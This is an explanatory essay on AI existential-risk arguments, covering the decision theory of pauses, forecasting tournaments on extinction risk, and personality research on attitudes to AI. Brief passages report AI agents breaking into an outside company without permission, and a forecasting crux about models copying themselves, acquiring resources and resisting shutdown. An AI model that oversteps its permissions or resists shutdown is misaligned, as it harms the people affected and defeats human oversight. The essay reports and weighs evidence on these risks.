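Waiting has a further benefit when a decision is irreversible and time will bring new information. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied projects such as dams, which permanently destroy a valley. They showed that it can be right to postpone such a project even if it looks worthwhile on average, because people who wait can still build the dam later, when they know more.

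Suppose a company thinks its new system has a 10% chance of being fatally misaligned. As before, a catastrophe loses 100, and a safe launch gains 10. Launching now is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100, or −1, so the company would do better never to launch. But suppose the company can wait a year, at a loss of 1, and run a test that reliably shows whether the system is safe. Nine times out of ten the company will launch and gain 10, and otherwise it will stop. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 1, or 8. If the test catches only half of unsafe systems, waiting is worth 3. If the test reveals nothing, the company has lost 1 and faces the same decision a year later.

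The result also changes if the company can withdraw a faulty system after losing only 5. Launching at once would then be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5, or 8.5, which is more than waiting for even a perfect test. Most software companies work like this, and they are right to when they can repair their mistakes cheaply.

Bostrom models a series of imperfect tests in which an AI system's chance of failing each test equals its current risk. Such tests can usually identify a very risky system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They are still useful because a company can launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. A pause with a fixed end date gives up this advantage, as does a company that would launch regardless of the results.

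Whether a pause is worthwhile therefore depends on what researchers can learn during it. They learn most if they have an advanced system to study and enough computing power to experiment on it, so a pause that forbids such experiments could waste much of the time it provides. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that experiments can't show how a system will behave once it is able to take over, a short pause before deployment would teach researchers little. In that case, the company should not launch until researchers have a theory good enough to predict the behaviour they can't safely test.

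Models of pauses are also easy to get wrong. Houlden (2024) added pauses to Jones's model from *The AI Dilemma* and later found an error in the code. Once the error was corrected, a pause became the best choice in some cases.

A delay can have permanent effects too. People who die during a pause cannot benefit when it ends. A temporary pause could also become a permanent ban, because whoever is in charge can always find a reason to wait a little longer. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps putting it off.

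Better medicine would make waiting for safer AI less deadly. Bostrom imagines researchers cutting age-related decline by 90% within five years, without superintelligence. Waiting 50 years for a safer system would then expose people to less risk of death than waiting ten years does now. This is an argument for building specialised medical AI first, which both optimists and alarmed people could support.

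### Vast losses and tiny probabilities

Under the threshold rule, a large enough *L* can justify almost any precaution, however small *p* is. Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, and Bostrom later turned it into a story. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a fantastic reward. Pascal doesn't believe him, but however low he puts the probability, the mugger can promise a reward big enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

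The journalist Dylan Matthews accused people who work on AI risk of reasoning this way. According to *A response to Matthews on AI risk*, people at a conference had told him that the work was enormously important even if its chance of success was arbitrarily small. Bostrom had already made a similar argument, and Häggström quotes his 2013 claim that cutting existential risk by "one millionth of one percentage point" is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. The arithmetic works if the future could contain 10 million billion people, since a hundred-millionth of that is 100 million. Häggström, who is very worried about AI, wrote in 2016 that the thought of politicians taking Bostrom's claim literally made him extremely uneasy.

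The objection has little force against people who think the risk is several per cent. Homeowners insure against fires that have a 1% chance of happening, and this isn't considered a mugging. The case for caution also doesn't need astronomical numbers. About eight billion people are alive today, so cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average, without counting future generations.

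Matthews could answer that one donor or researcher changes the risk by far less than a percentage point. That is true, but one voter in a national election, or one of the thousands of engineers who make aircraft safer, also has a very small effect. It is reasonable to judge a joint effort by its total effect and then ask what one person's share is worth. This defence works only if there is good evidence that the joint effort reduces the risk.

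When the probability really is minute, there are several ways to resist the mugger. Jones's approach caps how good or bad an outcome can be, so that no promise or threat can outweigh everything else. The cap also limits optimists' claims, such as promises of infinite wealth. Some philosophers would ignore probabilities below a certain level, such as one in a million. But a person could then ignore a serious danger by dividing it into a million separate scenarios and dismissing each one.

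A better reply is that speculation about tiny probabilities can support building AI as easily as it can support caution. One person may imagine that building AI has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying a vast future civilisation, and another that AI has the same chance of saving that civilisation from an asteroid. If neither has any evidence, neither story should decide what people do. The ordinary case for caution differs from a Pascal's mugging because it rests on evidence about how real systems behave, such as the records of the Hugging Face attack.

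A sceptic can apply the same test to his own view. LeCun reportedly puts the risk below 0.01%. At exactly 0.01%, with *L* = 100 and *r* = 0.2, he should accept a cost of at most 0.002 for the precaution, one five-hundredth of its cost in the original example. To justify the full cost, a campaigner would have to convince him that a catastrophe would be 50,000 times as bad as that cost. Each could fairly ask where the other's number came from.

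## Why forecasters disagree, and who has been right so far

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to find out where such numbers come from. The tournament covered AI, nuclear war, biological threats and climate change. About half of the 169 participants were experts on one of these dangers. The rest were superforecasters, generalists who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments.

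Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, describes the design in Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). Participants first made their forecasts alone, then worked in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. Next the organisers combined these into mixed teams, and finally each team read the other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage and had to give reasons. Those whose teammates found their explanations most useful won cash prizes.

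| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Human extinction from nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Human extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | almost the same |
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 12% | 2% |

The experts and the superforecasters nearly agreed about the risk from asteroids. Scientists know roughly how often large ones have hit the Earth, and with that record available, both groups gave a tiny probability. So the experts don't exaggerate every danger. They disagree with the superforecasters about dangers that have no such record.

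The AI experts and superforecasters also agreed more about what AI will be able to do than about its effects. The organisers defined an advanced AI system by a long list of abilities. The experts expected one by 2046 and the superforecasters by 2060. But the experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, and the superforecasters gave only 2–3%. The superforecasters seem to have expected society to absorb powerful AI slowly, much as Narayanan and Kapoor do.

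Over months of argument, the AI experts lowered their estimate of the chance of extinction from AI from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters went from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap in percentage points roughly halved, but the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger is not sure that persuasion produced even this change, because AI safety was getting more attention in the news at the time. He recalls an expert who based a forecast on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster who replied that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence. The slow format may not have helped. One participant, commenting on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, remembered waiting more than a week for feedback and having forgotten the question by the time it came.

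In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), the published account of the tournament, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when nobody can soon check their forecasts. They point out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else would be.

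The pattern of extreme long-range forecasts is weak evidence of bias, because it would also appear if the danger were real but some decades away. An engineer who thinks a dam will fail in 2080 has no reason to make unusual predictions about next year. Overestimating other people's worry is a mistake regardless of who is right about AI. However, most people assume that others think roughly as they do, which leads them to misjudge others only when their own views are unusual.

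### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the institute tried a more intensive method, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy and other effective altruists had recommended the concerned experts. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, also paid for the project. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* reported the results in the journal Risk Analysis in 2025.

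Participants spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts and arguing online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The discussions had little to do with these changes. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

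The definition of existential catastrophe covered only extinction or a collapse that, for a million years, kept the human population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. A future in which people live comfortably but AI permanently controls everything would not count. One reader of the results wrote that he thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes overall, so a looser definition could have produced quite different numbers.

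Adversarial collaborations elsewhere have had more effect, at least by the participants' account. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars whether their collaborations had changed anyone's beliefs. About 34% described some change, 24% described none, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify. But those scholars could often run a study whose results might count against one of them, which nobody could do for a catastrophe in 2100.

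### What the institute ruled out

The institute considered four explanations for the disagreement. One was that the participants had not engaged with each other or had misunderstood the opposing arguments. It found moderate evidence against this, because both groups could summarise the other side's case well. Karger also saw no sign that 1,000 hours of discussion would have resolved the disagreement when 50 or 100 had not.

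Another possibility was that the groups expected different things to happen in the next few years. If so, they should have been able to name questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their conclusions. Both groups spent much of the project looking for such questions, called cruxes. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

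The effect is so small because the sceptics gave such a finding only about a 1% chance. If it happened, their estimate of the risk of catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%. If it didn't, as they expected, their estimate would fall only to about 0.09%. Years without such a finding would somewhat reassure the concerned group, but not nearly enough to bring them to the sceptics' view.

The Hugging Face attack resembles the events this crux was meant to capture, but the evidence is mixed. METR's investigators described agents that broke into an outside company without permission, but did not show that the agents could keep themselves running while people tried to stop them. A sceptic could reasonably raise his estimate after reading their report and still say the crux had not been met.

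Individual participants did find questions whose answers would change their estimates considerably. A concerned participant who put the risk at 25% might name an event with a 20% chance that would lower her estimate to 6.2% if it happened and raise it to 29.7% if it did not. A sceptic who put the risk at 1% might name an equally likely event that would raise his estimate to 3.4% if it happened and lower it to 0.4% if it did not. By the institute's measure, learning the answer to such a question is 5–10% as informative as learning whether the catastrophe will occur.

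The two groups mostly chose different questions. The concerned participants wanted to know how alignment research would go. The sceptics wanted to see lethal new technologies or a real AI system seeking power in a harmful way, and theoretical arguments that one might do so did not persuade them much. Evidence that would change minds in one group would therefore often not change minds in the other. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities, which take up much of the public argument, were weak cruxes for both groups.

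One question was highly informative for everyone: whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. This could be deference to the group, but the institute thinks it more likely that people would take a trusted peer's change of mind as a sign that important new evidence had appeared.

### A disagreement about speed

The other two explanations had more support. The groups had different long-term expectations, which stemmed from different views of how the world works.

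Both groups expected people to build powerful AI by 2100, meaning AI that is better than humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields. The sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%. The sceptics also gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human lives very bad within the next thousand years, compared with 40% for the concerned group. But the groups differed widely on when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median date of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

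The people the project labelled "sceptics" were not complacent. Several thought their own estimates worryingly high, and one said that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. That is true of precautions that require little sacrifice, which are justified at either figure, but a long worldwide pause might be justified at 25% and not at 1%. Timing matters too, because a government that expects the danger in the twenty-fifth century has time to learn more before acting.

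The sceptics' worldview started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a sudden extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from what humans did to other species, since many large mammals died out on most continents after people arrived. The concerned group also trusted theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help predict the future. Neither starting point is foolish, and the dispute over AI gives no neutral way to choose between them, because the groups disagree partly about which kind of history is the better guide to AI.

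The organisers also noticed that the sceptics spent longer on each question, met more deadlines and answered more emails, which might mean they were more conscientious. Some early readers suspected that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. But nobody gave the participants a personality test, and people who do well in forecasting tournaments are likely to be diligent whatever they think about AI.

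### Facts, forecasts and values

The 22 participants may have been unusual. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the sources of disagreement in a much larger source, 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast from 2018 to 2026. They used a group of language models to break each guest's argument into its premises, including unstated ones, and then find where optimists and pessimists contradicted each other. On existential risk, this produced about 7,500 pairs of opposing arguments.

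| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causal (what leads to what) | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

A "root" disagreement is one that would remain if the speakers settled their other differences. Guests talked about current facts more than anything else but seldom disagreed over them. They disagreed mainly about what AI will do and how it will come to do it. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treat human extinction as unacceptable, though their estimates of the danger are about as far apart as possible. They differ over whether AI's abilities will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether society could recover from a serious failure.

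Koçak and colleagues therefore agree with the institute that the disagreement is mostly not about morals. Their method could miss some conflicts over values, because speakers often leave their values unstated and the models have to infer them. The sample consists of podcast guests, many of whom have something to promote. The results describe the reasons people give, which may not be what convinced them. Anxious and calm people would probably both express their feelings as forecasts, so temperament could still strongly influence a debate full of forecasts. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why people hold their premises.

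### Do sceptics know the arguments?

Some people who worry about AI think that sceptics haven't read enough about it. Field (2025) offers some support for this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)*. He asked 111 AI researchers and engineers how well they knew several ideas from AI safety. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. The term refers to the tendency of agents with different goals to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Among those who knew about "scalable oversight", methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the other respondents.

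The relationship is weak, though. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was –0.23, so knowledge of the concept accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. Causation could also run in the other direction, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Field tested the effect of reading directly by giving participants one of four short passages, three warnings about advanced technology and one ordinary news article. Opinions hardly changed, and he could not show that any warning had an effect.

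One short passage may not be a fair test. But the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration spent a median of 80 hours on the subject, could explain the case for concern, and still put the risk at about 0.1%. Ignorance can't explain their estimate, though it may explain some casual dismissals of the risk.

The most concerned people in the survey, meanwhile, knew slightly less than others about machine learning itself. The reverse argument, that they worry because they don't understand how the systems work, has little more support than the original, and Hinton and Bengio are obvious counterexamples.

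### People who expect the worst of everything

A less flattering explanation is that some people expect disaster in general. In the tournament, participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for biological threats and nuclear war. Matt Clancy, an economist who has used the tournament's forecasts to weigh the benefits of science against its dangers, has noted the same pattern.

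If a gloomy disposition raises all of a person's estimates, her figure for AI partly reflects her temperament. But estimates for different dangers could be correlated for other reasons. Someone who thinks governments handle emergencies badly should expect trouble from viruses, missiles and AI, and that belief might be well founded. The dangers are also connected, since AI could help someone design a pathogen or make a war between great powers more likely. And some people think only in whole percentages, so they give 1% for every danger they consider very unlikely.

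The correlation also doesn't show whether the high or the low estimates are wrong. Forecasters who give a low estimate for one risk tend to give low estimates for others, so the superforecasters' low figures for AI, pathogens and nuclear war might reflect a general confidence that things work out. A reader who discounts the high estimates as pessimistic should also be willing to discount the low ones as complacent.

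Comparing a forecaster's estimate for AI with her estimates for other risks is still useful. In the tournament, the AI experts' estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters', and the nuclear experts' estimate for nuclear war was about seven times the superforecasters'. By this measure, AI experts looked about as alarmed about their subject as nuclear experts were about theirs. The gap between experts and generalists may therefore have less to do with AI than with who becomes an expert on a catastrophe.

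### Who enters which field

People who think a danger is serious are more likely to spend their careers on it. Someone who finds the idea of AI takeover silly will rarely apply for an AI safety fellowship, and someone who is terrified of AI may not want to sell it. This could make opinion within each group look more uniform than the evidence warrants, even if nobody changed their mind after joining.

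Field's respondents fit this description. He asked them to rate the statement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The safety figure comes from no more than about ten people, most of whom Field found through a single fellowship in Cambridge. His survey also doesn't show whether people joined a field because of their views or acquired the views, or an interest in holding them, after they joined.

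The tournament had a similar problem. About 42% of its experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. The experts were also more likely to drop out before the end (51%, compared with 19% of the superforecasters). A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested that the experts who stayed must have been unusually open to strange ideas, since they were willing to spend months debating the end of the world with strangers. The organisers of the adversarial collaboration chose people because they disagreed, so the gap between 0.12% and 20% shows how far apart informed people can be, but not how opinion divides among experts as a whole.

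People often join a field because they already accept its premises, which makes agreement within the field weaker evidence but doesn't make the field wrong. Most astrologers believe in astrology, just as most seismologists believe that earthquakes are dangerous, and only the evidence each group can produce distinguishes the two cases. People who changed their minds when they had something to lose are more informative than those who joined a field already convinced. Hinton spent decades building neural networks before he began to warn about them, so selection can't account for his fears, though he could be mistaken.

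### What a number means

Many people also have no stable estimate of the risk. As part of the tournament, the organisers asked several hundred members of the public about the same risks. The median answer was a 2% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, between the superforecasters' figure and the experts'. The organisers then went back to the same people, gave them eight or ten examples of rare events with their true probabilities, and asked again. This time the median was one in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

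Grace and colleagues cited this experiment as a warning about surveys. The new question differed from the old one in two ways: it supplied examples, and it asked for odds instead of percentages. Readers of the announcement disagreed about which difference mattered more. One observed that 0.1% sounds small but the same probability sounds large when written as "one in a thousand". When the researchers later removed the least likely example from the list, several respondents chose the lowest number that remained.

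Those respondents were probably using the number to mean "hardly any chance at all". Officials do much the same. In Rodriguez and Harris's interview, Karger recounts how Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, told a New York Times podcast that she had to be an optimist about AI. Asked whether that meant she saw no chance of extinction, she said it was not zero, "maybe like 15%".

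By 2024 nobody had repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters. An employee of the institute expected a much smaller effect, since most experts had already thought about the question and superforecasters regularly work with probabilities. A critic answered that even a thousandfold reduction would transform the debate. It is some reassurance that the experts gave 0.004% for natural causes, which shows they could write down a very small number when they meant one, so their 3% for AI was presumably deliberate. Even so, two people who carefully choose 3% and 1% may have the same vague worry and differ only in how they turn it into a number.

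### The forecasts that have come due

We may be able to judge between the groups by their records, if not by their arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the institute scored the forecasts on them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The table shows the probability each group had given to the progress AI made, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*.

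| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. The likelihood ratio on each row is between two and four in the experts' favour. The four ratios are not independent, because the same general improvement in AI lies behind all of them, so multiplying them together would overstate the evidence. They are closer to one moderately strong piece of evidence that the experts understood the pace of AI better.

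Across all 38 questions, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate, and the small differences between them were not statistically significant. The experts were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, so enthusiasm for their own subject may explain part of their success on AI.

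Individual forecasters of either kind also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. This was partly because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. The median of all the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical participant's forecasts.

The institute compared each person's accuracy with their estimates of the risk by 2100 and found correlations that were all close to zero. People who forecast the near term well were about as worried as people who forecast it badly. Karger had warned in 2024 that this might happen. Rapid change can look much like little change at first, and worried and unworried participants had made surprisingly similar forecasts about the next few years. When two people predict nearly the same thing, the outcome can't show which of them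 was right.

The institute has since set up a standing panel to forecast AI progress. In 2026 it said recent results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating how fast AI was improving. Experts had apparently not corrected the error of 2022, or had corrected it too slowly.

### Sceptics and scenario writers

Public commentators are harder to score because they seldom give probabilities. Alexander traces Pinker's doubts about further progress to 2019, when GPT-2 was new, well before the 2022 and 2023 remarks that later models made outdated. Alexander also says his own 2022 guess, that machine intelligence grows with scale roughly as animal intelligence grows with neuron count, has predicted events fairly well.

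Alexander chose these remarks to win an argument, and "I doubt it will improve exponentially" is too vague to mark right or wrong. But each time Pinker erred, he expected too little of AI, and he has since admitted to underestimating language models. His forecasts about what AI will fail to do therefore deserve less weight.

Some of the other side's forecasts have been too fast. In early 2026, the *AI 2027* team graded its predictions for 2025 and estimated that AI had advanced on the measurable questions at about two-thirds of the scenario's pace. That is a good result for a detailed story that many readers had dismissed as science fiction, and the team deserves credit for checking. But it is a self-assessment, and the predictions that came due concerned abilities and business, so the part in which AI kills nearly everyone is still untested.

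Some of the most successful forecasters worry more about AI than the tournament's superforecasters do. A reader of the institute's announcement noted that the forecasting group Samotsvety and the prediction site Metaculus had both done very well in a contest Alexander ran, and that both gave higher estimates of the risk of catastrophe from AI. He acknowledged that the sample was tiny, that these forecasters move in the same circles, and that he might have noticed the pattern because he shared their view.

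### From capabilities to catastrophe

A correct forecast of AI's rise is little evidence that the forecaster is also right about its dangers. The risk has two parts, the chance that people build powerful AI and the chance of catastrophe if they do. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics gave powerful AI by 2100 a 90% chance and catastrophe a 0.12% chance, which implies a risk of about 0.13% if powerful AI is built (0.12 ÷ 0.9). The same calculation gives about 23% for the concerned group. Both results are rough because they divide one median by another. If the sceptics became certain that powerful AI was coming, their estimate of catastrophe would rise only from 0.12% to about 0.13%.

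Forecasters disagree almost entirely about what happens after powerful AI arrives, and benchmark scores provide hardly any evidence about that. Someone who correctly predicted in 1950 how much people would fly would have needed a separate theory to predict how many would die in crashes. For AI, that theory has to cover whether engineers can control the systems, how hard it is to kill everyone, and how well governments and companies respond to early failures. A person can be bad at predicting test scores and good at judging institutions, or the reverse.

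The record on capabilities does matter for sceptics whose low estimates of risk depend on slow change. Suppose someone sees a 30% chance that AI ends badly, spread evenly over a thousand years because he expects society to change gradually. If he learned that everything would happen ten times as fast, the whole 30% would fall within the next century. Faster progress on benchmarks doesn't prove that the rest of the world will speed up, since hospitals and power grids still change slowly. But benchmark progress is the only part anyone has been able to check, and the superforecasters underestimated its speed, so those who gave low numbers mainly because they expected a long wait should raise them. Sceptics who think AI will be controllable however quickly it comes don't have this reason to raise theirs.

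More of the tournament's questions, and most of those from the adversarial collaboration, will have answers in 2030. The results on dangerous behaviour and alignment should be more informative than another round of test scores, because those are the subjects on which participants said they would change their minds. If METR or a similar organisation finds by then that models can copy themselves and resist being shut down, the sceptics will have been wrong about something they gave about a one-in-a-hundred chance. They have said they would then put the risk at 1%.

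## What personality research finds about attitudes to AI

Psychologists have given thousands of people personality tests and asked them about AI, but the people in the adversarial collaboration took no such test. Most of these researchers use the Big Five, a standard description of personality by five traits. Openness is curiosity and a liking for new ideas, and conscientiousness is diligence and self-discipline. Extraversion is sociability, agreeableness is warmth and trust in others, and neuroticism is a tendency to be anxious and easily upset.

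There is some evidence that anxious people tend to fear AI and that curious or trusting people tend to like it, but the effects are small and vary between groups. Most researchers ask how people feel about AI in general, which is a different question from how likely AI is to kill everyone.

### Trust, and how much a trait explains

Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes Towards AI*, measured nine traits in 298 American adults who do paid tasks on Amazon's MTurk website. Participants rated twelve statements about their thoughts and feelings towards AI and how they would act towards it. The average score was mildly positive, at 3.6 on a scale from 1 to 5.

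Agreeable people liked AI more. With age, gender and the rest of the Big Five held constant, a person one standard deviation above average in agreeableness (more agreeable than about 84% of people) scored 0.29 standard deviations higher, or about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. People with a strong conspiracy mentality (a readiness to believe that secret groups direct events) scored 0.22 standard deviations lower. Older people were also more negative about AI. Neuroticism made no detectable difference, although Stein and colleagues had expected it to.

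Stein and colleagues think trust underlies both main results. Few people can check how an AI system works, so most have to rely on the companies that build it. If this is right, someone's dislike of AI may partly be a judgement about its makers, and that judgement could be correct. They also say that objections to AI may be justified.

Together, the traits, age and gender explained 14% of the variation in attitudes. The Big Five accounted for about 8 percentage points of this and conspiracy mentality for about 4. The "Dark Triad" of narcissism (self-importance), psychopathy (impulsive callousness) and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people) added less than 1. The other 86% came from things the researchers didn't measure and from noise in the answers.

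The study has some weaknesses. It used a single sample that was two-thirds men. The researchers had planned to exclude anyone who finished in under four minutes, but they lowered the limit to three when they saw how many people the four-minute limit would remove. They report that the stricter limit gave nearly the same results.

In Japan, *GAAIS-J* found a correlation of –0.17 between neuroticism and positive attitudes to AI. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one measure that the other explains, so neuroticism explains about 3% of the variation in attitudes. Among 100 people who are more neurotic than the median person, about 55 would be less positive about AI than the median person, compared with 50 if there were no relationship. Openness and conscientiousness each had a correlation of 0.30 with positive attitudes, so each explains about 9% of the variation. That is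 enough to notice in a large survey, but guesses about a stranger's view of AI based on a personality test would often be wrong.

### Are anxious people more afraid of AI?

Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano came closer to the subject of catastrophe in *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, which reports a June 2023 survey of 402 Americans. People who were more neurotic or lonelier viewed AI's large-scale impact less favourably, while those who were more agreeable, sociable, self-confident or familiar with technology viewed it more favourably. Most participants disagreed with the gloomiest statements.

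Participants in Guingrich and Graziano's study said how far they agreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world", according to Hedrih (2026) in *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*. The study did not ask for probabilities, so someone who thinks a takeover has a 5% chance could agree or disagree, depending on how much that chance troubles her. The wording also accounts for part of the link with neuroticism, because neurotic people worry more about most things. The study's short personality test asks people directly whether they are anxious and easily upset, so a link between that answer and "I worry" is unsurprising.

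Other studies of neuroticism have conflicting results. In surveys of 367 people in Germany and 879 in China, more neurotic people were more afraid of AI. Once the researchers took other traits into account, a small link remained in Germany but not in China. Their measure of fear combined three statements: that the person fears AI, that AI will destroy humankind, and that it will cause many job losses, so someone who worries only about job losses could get the same score as someone who worries only about extinction.

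Some studies found opposite results. *The relationship between medical students' attitudes toward artificial intelligence and their personality* found that among 253 Chinese medical students, more neurotic students had less negative attitudes to AI (a correlation of –0.26). Agreeable students scored higher on both positive and negative attitudes. In *Nursing Students' Personality Traits and Their Attitude toward Artificial Intelligence*, agreeable students were more negative than positive, the opposite of what Stein and colleagues found. A review, *What Does the Attitude Towards AI Depend On?*, concludes that there is no definitive answer. It describes a British study that found no link with neuroticism and a Turkish study in which agreeableness was the only Big Five trait linked to negative attitudes.

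Findings on extraversion are also mixed. *Who Likes Artificial Intelligence?* (2022), a survey of 1,530 South Korean adults, linked it to negative emotions about AI. But in *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?*, women who were more extraverted were less likely to see ChatGPT as a danger to humanity. Stein and colleagues suggest that broad traits can make people both more and less favourable to AI. An extravert may be less apprehensive about new things in general, but may also value human company and dislike the idea of machines replacing it.

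Part of the confusion is probably that "AI" means different things to different people. A medical student may think of software that reads scans, and a factory worker may think of robots. Taken together, the surveys of the general public make it likely that neuroticism and fear of AI are weakly linked, but they don't support the idea that fear of AI is mostly anxiety.

These studies also don't show that temperament causes the fear. Hinks (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Perceptions and Life Satisfaction*, analysed 2021 data from 39 European countries and found that people with negative views of AI were less satisfied with their lives. Unhappy people may view AI more negatively, but fear of AI might also make people unhappy, and somebody whose job is at risk from automation has reason to be both unhappy and afraid of AI. Nearly all these researchers questioned people only once, so they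 cannot tell these explanations apart. Guingrich and Graziano did run an experiment, but they could only randomly assign people to a ten-minute conversation with a chatbot, not to a temperament.

### Feeling in control and disliking risk

Some psychologists suspect the optimists of bias instead. In his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*, DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman used the phrase "pessimism aversion" for people's habit of turning away from predictions they find too dark. The psychologist Christian Montag and his colleagues developed a questionnaire to measure AI pessimism aversion, which they define as an overly optimistic view of AI's benefits that neglects its dangers. *On pessimism aversion in the context of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports their results from an international sample of 543 people.

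They compared it with locus of control, an idea the psychologist Julian Rotter set out in 1966. As *From Locus of Control to Fear* explains, people with an internal locus believe that their own choices largely determine what happens to them, while people with an external locus attribute more to chance or other people. Those with an internal locus had more positive attitudes to AI, and pessimism aversion statistically accounted for part of this link. Perhaps people who feel in control of their own lives also assume that humanity will control AI, which would be an unsafe inference because a person can have a good deal of control over her career and none over what OpenAI does.

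This research defines pessimism aversion in terms of "overly" optimistic views, but judging a view overly optimistic requires knowing how dangerous AI is, which is disputed. Scores for pessimism aversion also overlapped strongly with answers to simple questions about liking or disliking AI, so the questionnaire may mostly measure enthusiasm for AI. A sceptic could write a matching questionnaire for "optimism aversion", and people who are alarmed about AI would score highly on it.

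Montag and his colleagues also expected risk-averse people to be less prone to pessimism aversion, but were surprised to find risk aversion and pessimism aversion roughly unrelated. This result is less surprising if, as in Jones's model, risk aversion affects how much danger people will accept rather than how much they think there is. A study of attitudes to AI could easily miss this effect, because it shows up only when researchers ask about policy.

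Women are often more wary of AI than men. Stephany and Duszynski (*Women Worry, Men Adopt?*, 2026) analysed British government surveys of 9,172 people from 2023 and 2024. For personal purposes, 20.9% of men and 15.5% of women used generative AI (systems that produce text or images) at least once a week. The gap was wider among people concerned about AI's effects on society, particularly on mental health and the environment. Among young, digitally skilled people with strong concerns, the gap exceeded 45 percentage points in some groups. Because these groups stand out for having the largest gaps, a repeat of the survey would probably find smaller gaps in them.

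Stephany and Duszynski argue that women may be responding reasonably to harms that companies haven't fixed, and that nobody should treat men's lower concern as the correct level. They don't think women are simply more timid. They also say the evidence is mixed on whether attitudes to risk explain differences in the use of digital technology. The surveys questioned different people each year, so they can't show whether concern made any particular woman stop using AI.

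That research mostly concerns social harms, and there is little sign that the gender difference extends to extinction. *Assessing Student Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence across Engineering Education* (2025) reports the p(doom) estimates of 664 engineering students. Their estimates were sharply split between low and high, but had no significant link with gender, department or degree. The survey defined p(doom) only as the probability of "catastrophic outcomes", so the students did not all have the same event in mind.

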